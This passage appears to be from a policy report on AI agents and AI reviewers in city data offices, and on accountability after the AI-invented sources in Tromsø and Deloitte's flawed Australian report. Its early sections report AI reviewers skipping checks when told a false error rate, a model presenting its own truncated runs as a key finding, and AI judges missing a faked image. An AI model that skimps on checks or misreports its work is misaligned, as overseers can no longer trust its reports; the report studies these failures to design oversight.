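When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it nearly always checked everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, it looked nothing up in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in about half of them, and at 10% or higher it checked every line in all of them. These choices were close to what the arithmetic in its instructions implied, although a few lookups would sometimes have been better than none.

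Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs, 30% of which contained an error, but told it that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. It left a wrong figure in nine briefs (22.5%), compared with none when it was given the true rate. Based on the time values in the instructions, understating the error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes for missed errors.

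Every time the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, but it didn't look often enough. In another version, Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

To keep an AI reviewer from checking too little, a data office can list the checks that every analysis needs, such as rerunning the code and tracing each number to its query, and have ordinary software record whether the reviewer did them. The office shouldn't leave the amount of checking to the reviewer's discretion or tell it that the city's agent is usually reliable. People also check less when they trust a tool too much, but their effort is harder to control.

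The experiment tested only one reviewer model, on figures with exact right answers that it could look up. A reviewer can't look up the effect of the extra trees on complaints, because the 311 file doesn't show how many complaints there would have been without them.

Lijo also found a case where review was a waste. The smaller model that wrote ordinary drafts, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes in 140 briefs. Having a second model check a set of its drafts corrected nothing, and the pair cost 2.2 times as much as the larger model working alone. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below some threshold, one needs a run of clean audits of roughly

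3 / threshold

A city willing to accept errors in 5% of its routine findings would need about 60 consecutive audits without an error before it could stop checking them. At a 1% threshold, it would need about 300. The hypothetical office gets 120 low-stakes analyses a year, so 300 audits would take two and a half years, and the city would almost certainly have changed models by then. The audits also have to cover the same kind of task as the findings the city wants to stop checking, because 60 error-free audits of pothole counts are no evidence about how well an agent estimates what a programme achieved.

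### How good current models are at research

Companies have since replaced at least some of the models used in the reviewing experiments. The best recent evidence on whether their successors can handle research comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre.

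An average of 82% is impressive, but it doesn't mean the office can skip 82% of the review. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round that included an error any data office should recognise. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set the limit on the length of their responses too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models. An agent makes the same kind of error if it mistakes a change in the 311 system for an effect of street trees.

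In that round the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. Epoch now partly automates one basic kind of chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. The data office could reasonably do the same with charts of pothole reports.

The most worrying result for reviewers in the November report is that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Suppose a planner writes that complaints fell 3 percentage points more than in similar neighbourhoods, while the agent's version gives 20%. If the office asks the same model to choose between them, it may favour the agent's version for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Using another company's model avoids the most direct form of the problem. It is safer to ask a model for specific faults in each version and let a person choose.

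A reviewing model may also lack whatever skill the first model lacked. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a faked 3D image that GPT-5.5 produced. A judge could detect the fake only by opening the project file and inspecting the geometry, and an AI judge that can't reliably use the software won't do that. Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor had the code and still passed many runs from agents that had gone looking for support, so access alone isn't enough.

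### Dividing the work

The evidence supports giving AI the checks that have a definite answer, and using it to assist with the others.

| Check | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Do the code, totals, dates and signs hold up? | Software or an AI reviewer, on every analysis |
| Does each figure in the text match the output? | An AI reviewer with a fixed list and a count of what it opened |
| Are there errors of method? | Two or more AI models suggest them, and a person judges the suggestions |
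| Is anything missing, such as a comparison group or earlier runs? | A person with a checklist and the server's log |
| Does the analysis suit the decision? | A person who knows what the decision is |
| Did something happen that the data don't show? | Someone who works in the service |

AI may well help a reviewer by suggesting comparison neighbourhoods that the planner forgot, but somebody still has to decide whether they are similar enough.

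In the hypothetical office, the low-stakes analyses would gain most from this division of work. Two hours is barely enough for a person to rerun the code and read the result. If an AI reviewer has already done the mechanical checks, the person can spend that time on whether the question was right and whether the finding is as routine as the department claims. The 20 high-stakes analyses would probably also take less than 60 hours each, but nobody has measured how much less, so a city shouldn't cut posts in expectation of the savings.

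The city would do better to keep all four reviewers and spend the saved time on the random sample, on talking to departments, and on planting errors to test the AI reviewers whenever it changes models. The reviewers need to be experienced, since the remaining work is the difficult part. This could make recruitment harder, because many junior analysts learn to judge an analysis by rerunning other people's code. A city that hands all of that work to AI will have to train them some other way.

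A small city with 20 analyses a year in the same proportions would need only 264 hours of reviewing, less than a fifth of one reviewer's time. But if its only analyst produced the analyses, it would still need to borrow someone to review the two that matter most. An AI reviewer can rerun the analyst's code, but it can't replace the independent assurer, because a named person has to be accountable for the check.

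## How a finding is contested and who answers when it is wrong

A city that names an assurer for the tree study still has to decide what that person must answer for if the finding is wrong, and how someone who doubts the finding can object before the council votes on the funding.

### Actor and forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor answers to, such as a manager, a court or a council committee. The forum can ask for an explanation of the actor's conduct and pass judgement on it, and the actor may face consequences.

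For the tree finding, the parks director is the actor and the budget office is the forum. If the budget office never asks about similar neighbourhoods, or can't cut the request when the answer is poor, the director fills in a form but isn't held accountable for the finding.

The definition concerns conduct, so a person can give a good account of a finding that turns out to be wrong. For example, a planner who fixed the method in advance and reported every run may have been unlucky with the weather. If the planner had instead run the agent ten times and deleted nine of the runs, they could not give a good account, even if the trees really worked.

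The agent cannot be penalized, so a person has to answer for the finding, and the city has several candidates. Suppose the council doubles the tree budget, and auditors find a year later that the true figure was 3%. The director points to the data office, which reviewed the finding. The data office replies that it checked only the arithmetic. The planner blames the agent for choosing the method, the people who wrote the agent's instructions say that checking was the planner's job, and the company that sells the model cites its terms of use.

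Each of them has a point. Goldsmith and Yang list "fragmented responsibility" among the risks of AI in city government, and Green's police cases show how whoever used the system last can end up being blamed. Review can make the problem worse, because it gives the director one more person to blame. Two failures from 2025 show how this happens.

### Tromsø's invented research

In February 2025 Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway with severe money problems, opened a public consultation on a plan to close schools. The background report cited research that didn't exist. The municipality hired PwC to find out how this had happened. According to PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), staff had asked ChatGPT to summarise a text about school size and then to supply sources for it. PwC lists seven invented sources.

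Plenty of people had a chance to catch them:

| Who | What they did with the report |
|---|---|
| Working group of three | Did most of the writing. Members checked their own text, and the group didn't finish checking the reference list |
| Wider project group | Read as much as each member saw fit |
| A section head for schools | Had formal responsibility for approving the work, but took little part in it |
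| Education director and municipal director | Received the documents on a Friday, with the presentation to unit heads due on Monday |
| Staff at the University of Tromsø | Looked up the references while preparing a consultation response |

The university staff found the errors. Somebody inside the municipality had already asked, in a comment on the draft, whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody followed it up. PwC says this was partly because no single person had final responsibility for quality.

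Tromsø had rules in place. Its AI policy, adopted in September 2024, barred staff from assuming that AI text was correct. The education department had a six-stage procedure for political cases that included quality assurance, but some of the working group had never heard of it. The project's risk analysis listed 21 risks but not AI, although the notes of one project meeting had included a warning to staff to be careful with it.

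The education director, Kari Henriksen, stepped down, citing a leader's duty to take responsibility for errors in her area. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reported that she stayed on as an adviser and that the consultation stopped for half a year. During that time, families did not know whether their schools would close.

Two local newspapers disagree about whether the AI scandal also led to the municipal director's departure. *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026), which describes the work of the newspaper iTromsø, lists his departure among the results of that work. *Kommunedirektøren og anbudsskandalen* (Rypeng, Endresen and colleagues, 2026), from its rival Nordlys, attributes it to a separate scandal over public contracts. Both are entries for a journalism prize, so both papers have a reason to claim credit. Nordlys is probably right, because the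 director left six months after the AI story broke and just after new revelations about the contracts.

PwC concluded that the invented sources hadn't affected the proposal, because the council had decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. That decision explains why the plan closed schools, but not why it closed those particular ones. PwC itself found it unclear what had determined the proposed structure, so it is hard to rule out AI. In September 2025 iTromsø reported that staff had also asked ChatGPT which schools could close. This doesn't prove that anybody used the answer, but PwC's account of how staff used ChatGPT is much narrower than the newspaper's.

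The origin of a number can quickly get lost when another organisation reuses it. The newspaper iTromsø says it used its own AI research tool to calculate the cost per pupil at each school and published the results, and that the municipality then put the figures into its school report. If a figure had been wrong, a parent would have had to work out whether to complain to the municipality or to the newspaper.

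### Deloitte's assurance review

In the Australian case, the flawed report was itself a review, written by a contractor. In December 2024 the federal employment department hired Deloitte for independent advice on whether the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers, worked as intended. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the department published it.

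Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors in Deloitte's report, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. The report credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she never wrote. It also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment (Paoli, 2025). On 22 August a journalist put some of the errors to the department. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, emailed Deloitte at 1:41 that afternoon and asked for a response the same day. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released that email and the letters that followed.

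Deloitte explained itself in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. The employment department had agreed to one use of AI, for analysing computer code. Just before delivery, Deloitte's team had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Every team member had received training in responsible use of AI, including the importance of checking output against its sources. The team had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

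The same letter said that the employment department had been told what caused the errors. Rishniw denied this, writing that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had "at no point" attributed them to AI. She asked the firm to correct the record and to repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the A$439,000 contract. Deloitte agreed to repay the instalment.

Deloitte then reviewed the report again under its own chief risk officer, corrected it and stood by its findings. Region reported that the new version, published on 3 October, removed more than a dozen errors. The findings may well be sound, because most of the work concerned the IT system and not the legal literature. But the only people known to have rechecked the whole report worked for the firm that wrote it. The refund compensated the department but not jobseekers, who also had an interest in whether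 the findings were right.

In both cases, academics who knew the literature found errors that the official reviewers had missed. Invented references are among the easiest errors to find, since anyone can search a library catalogue for a book. If a report had real references but no comparison group, probably nobody would have noticed the flaw.

### Who should answer, and what that does to the reviewer

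A city can place responsibility in several ways, and each gives the reviewer different reasons to be careful.

| Who answers | Likely effect on the review |
|---|---|
| The decision-maker alone | The reviewer has little at stake and passes most findings |
| The reviewer alone | The reviewer blocks anything doubtful, and departments stop checking their own work |
| The head of the organisation | The head either pays for better checks or discourages bad news |
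| The contractor or vendor | The city skips its own checks because it has paid for someone else's |
| Each person for their own task | The reviewer does the promised checks carefully, but has a reason to promise few |

A little arithmetic explains the difference between the top two rows. Let p be the chance that a finding is misleading. A reviewer who cared only about avoiding blame would pass the finding if

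p × blame for passing a bad finding < (1 − p) × blame for blocking a good one

If passing a bad finding brings nine times as much blame as blocking a good one, a reviewer trying to minimize blame will pass only findings with less than a 10% chance of being misleading. That threshold may be about right for a hospital closure. If nobody complains about blocked findings, the same reviewer will block everything that isn't certain, and will pass everything if the director takes all the blame for bad findings. Professional pride also helps, but a city shouldn't rely on it alone.

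Holding a contractor liable is a weak substitute for checking its work. Deloitte lost about a fifth of its fee, and only after outsiders had found the errors. A city that buys a general-purpose model can usually claim even less, because vendors' standard terms tend to make the customer responsible for checking the output. The AQuA Book's rule that the commissioning department stays accountable for a contractor's analysis is therefore sensible.

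It seems best for each person to answer for their own task, provided the tasks are in writing. The planner would answer for the log of runs, the data office for the checks in its assurance statement, and whoever maintains the agent for its instructions. The director would answer to the council for the decision to use the finding, and couldn't use the review to shift that responsibility to someone else. The approver should set the list of checks, so that reviewers can't promise too little. The random re-examination of old findings would show whether reviewers had done the checks.

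This arrangement also protects careful reviewers. If an analyst did every listed check and still passed a misleading finding, they can defend their work, and the city should change the list instead of punishing them. Henriksen's resignation was honourable, but replacing the director would not by itself have made anyone responsible for checking the references.

### Disagreement inside the government

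A reviewer's ruling can be wrong too, so a department needs a way to dispute it. An analyst may also object to how colleagues use a sound finding. Both kinds of objection are easy to suppress, and Tromsø's contracts scandal shows in unusual detail how that happens. The scandal did not involve AI, but the problem was much the same, because an expert unit had to tell its superiors that something they wanted was unsound.

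According to Rypeng and colleagues, the municipality's procurement unit refused to approve changes to a large building contract because it considered them illegal. The unit was then excluded from the process with the municipal director's approval. Managers obtained a new opinion from a hired adviser who had no expertise in procurement and whose own firm was earning money from the same project. For another building, the municipality asked a consultancy to assess a tender that the consultancy had handled itself, and it found no fault with its own work.

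Tromsø's procurement unit sent a formal warning about the municipal director's conduct, at first to the wrong person because the municipality hadn't updated its instructions. Managers reclassified the warning as a "deviation", the category for routine faults, and marked it as resolved. It was lost among 12,000 other deviations, and the municipal auditor, who had asked to see any warnings, never received it. The municipality has since rewritten its rules.

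A city could prevent most of this cheaply. An objection should go to someone other than the person it concerns, and the recipient shouldn't be able to relabel or close it alone. Anyone giving a second opinion should be qualified and have no stake in the answer, and neither side should choose that person alone. The objection should also stay attached to the finding. The city could record it in the decisions log that the Government Analysis Function recommends, adding a column for who disagreed.

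Some agencies have long had formal procedures for dissent. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with an official position can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel that took no part in the decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can suggest one panel member. A senior manager then rules in writing, and the employee can appeal. The US State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from the Vietnam War, lets staff send objections about foreign policy directly to senior officials. Dissenters are entitled to a reply but not to a new analysis, so the nuclear regulator's procedure is the better model for disputes about evidence.

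A full panel would be excessive for a dispute about street trees. Suppose the data office says spending on the trees reduced complaints by 3 percentage points, and the parks director thinks the office chose the wrong neighbourhoods for the comparison. Each side could write down, on one page, the exact choice it disputes and what it would choose instead. An analyst from the budget office or a neighbouring city would then run the study both ways. If the office's list of neighbourhoods gives 3 points and the director's gives 4, the difference is too small to argue over. If the director's gives 12, the budget director needs to see both figures and the reasons for each.

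The procedure needs a deadline, say ten working days, and a rule for what happens if the dispute is still unresolved by then. The fairest rule is probably to let the request go ahead without the disputed claim. The director can then still ask for tree funding on other grounds, and neither side can win by stalling.

Re-analysis doesn't help an analyst who objects to how others use a finding. If the mayor's press office announces that trees cut complaints by a fifth and leaves out the limits in the assurance statement, the announcement is false even though the analysis is sound. The analyst needs the right to ask for a correction and to appeal to someone else if the press office refuses. The approver is the obvious person to hear that appeal, having signed off the finding with its limits attached. The city also has to forbid retaliation and let someone outside the analyst's chain of command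 investigate it.

### Rights for individuals

People outside the government have legal rights to contest some uses of AI, and the European rights are the most extensive. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a contract or consent allows the automated decision, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

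The word "solely" leaves room for the token human step that Green objected to. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 may therefore still apply when an official makes the final decision but always follows the model.

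Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions in which a person takes part. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the AI to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right is limited to most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and to people who believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems. This would make explanations harder to give, because organisations would not yet have to keep all the records that a good explanation depends on.

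Neither right would have helped the families in Tromsø. Closing a school affects hundreds of children, but ChatGPT hadn't used any individual child's data to reach a decision about that child. The street-tree finding is even further outside these laws' scope. A resident whose neighbourhood lost its library money to the tree programme couldn't use Article 22 or Article 86 to challenge the 20%, because nobody had made a decision about them individually. New York's planned complaints process has a similar gap.

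### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Even when AI assesses individuals, people may have more influence before a city starts using it than after. Amsterdam wanted a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for closer review. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025 and described a city that had tried hard to do it properly. Staff left out characteristics such as nationality and gender, chose a type of model that people can inspect, tested it for bias and consulted outside experts. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the team adjusted the weights in the training data until the gap had largely closed.

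The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients. Its members objected to the whole idea because they thought it treated people who needed help as suspects. Making the model less biased would not have resolved that objection. The city still went ahead with a pilot in 2023.

On live applications the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city ended the project that year.

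The Participation Council could ask questions and pass judgement, but it couldn't impose consequences. The pilot led the city to drop Smart Check because it measured something the city had said it cared about, and because the city had not yet committed to the model. Had Smart Check performed well, the city would probably have kept it, even though the council's objection would have been just as strong. A pilot can show whether a model is accurate and how its errors are distributed, but whether a city should screen welfare applicants this way is a political question, and the people affected need a forum that can decide it.

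### Contesting an analysis behind a policy

When a finding shapes a budget or a policy, outsiders mostly have to rely on older tools: consultations, freedom of information laws, auditors, the press and elections. These worked in Tromsø, though partly by luck. The municipality published its references, the consultation gave the university a reason to look them up, and the council hadn't yet voted. If the report had been an internal budget paper, the invented research would very likely have stayed in it.

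The newspapers had much more trouble finding out how staff had used ChatGPT. Giske and colleagues describe building their own AI detector, which could show only that passages resembled AI text. They asked for the chat logs, and the municipality refused, changing its reasons several times and arguing that the logs weren't documents. iTromsø then discovered that the municipality had already sent them to PwC. After months of appeals, the county governor, who hears such complaints, decided that Norway's freedom of information law covers chat logs. The newspaper received several hundred pages, which by its account showed the project leader telling ChatGPT not to quality-check the text and sources.

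This ruling may matter more for contesting policy analysis than either of the European rights, because it lets outsiders see what an official asked for. But that is possible only if a log exists. In Tromsø, staff had mainly used private ChatGPT accounts, and PwC found that the project group had no archiving guidelines. Outsiders as well as reviewers could use the log on a city's own server if the city treated it as an official record from the start.

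For findings behind large budget requests, the city could publish the report, the code, the prompts and the assurance statement three weeks before the vote. Anyone could send in a specific objection, and the data office would have to answer the serious ones in writing, with a copy to the council. Most findings would attract no comments, and a few would attract many from people who dislike the policy. The office could answer those comments together, but it would have to look carefully at a specific objection, such as one from a retired arborist who remembered that the power company had pruned four of the ten neighbourhoods.

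Some findings draw on confidential records that the city can't publish, such as child welfare files. An outsider can still question the method, but only someone with access to the records can rerun the analysis. For these findings, the city could let a council committee refer an objection to the comptroller's auditors, who can examine the files without releasing them.
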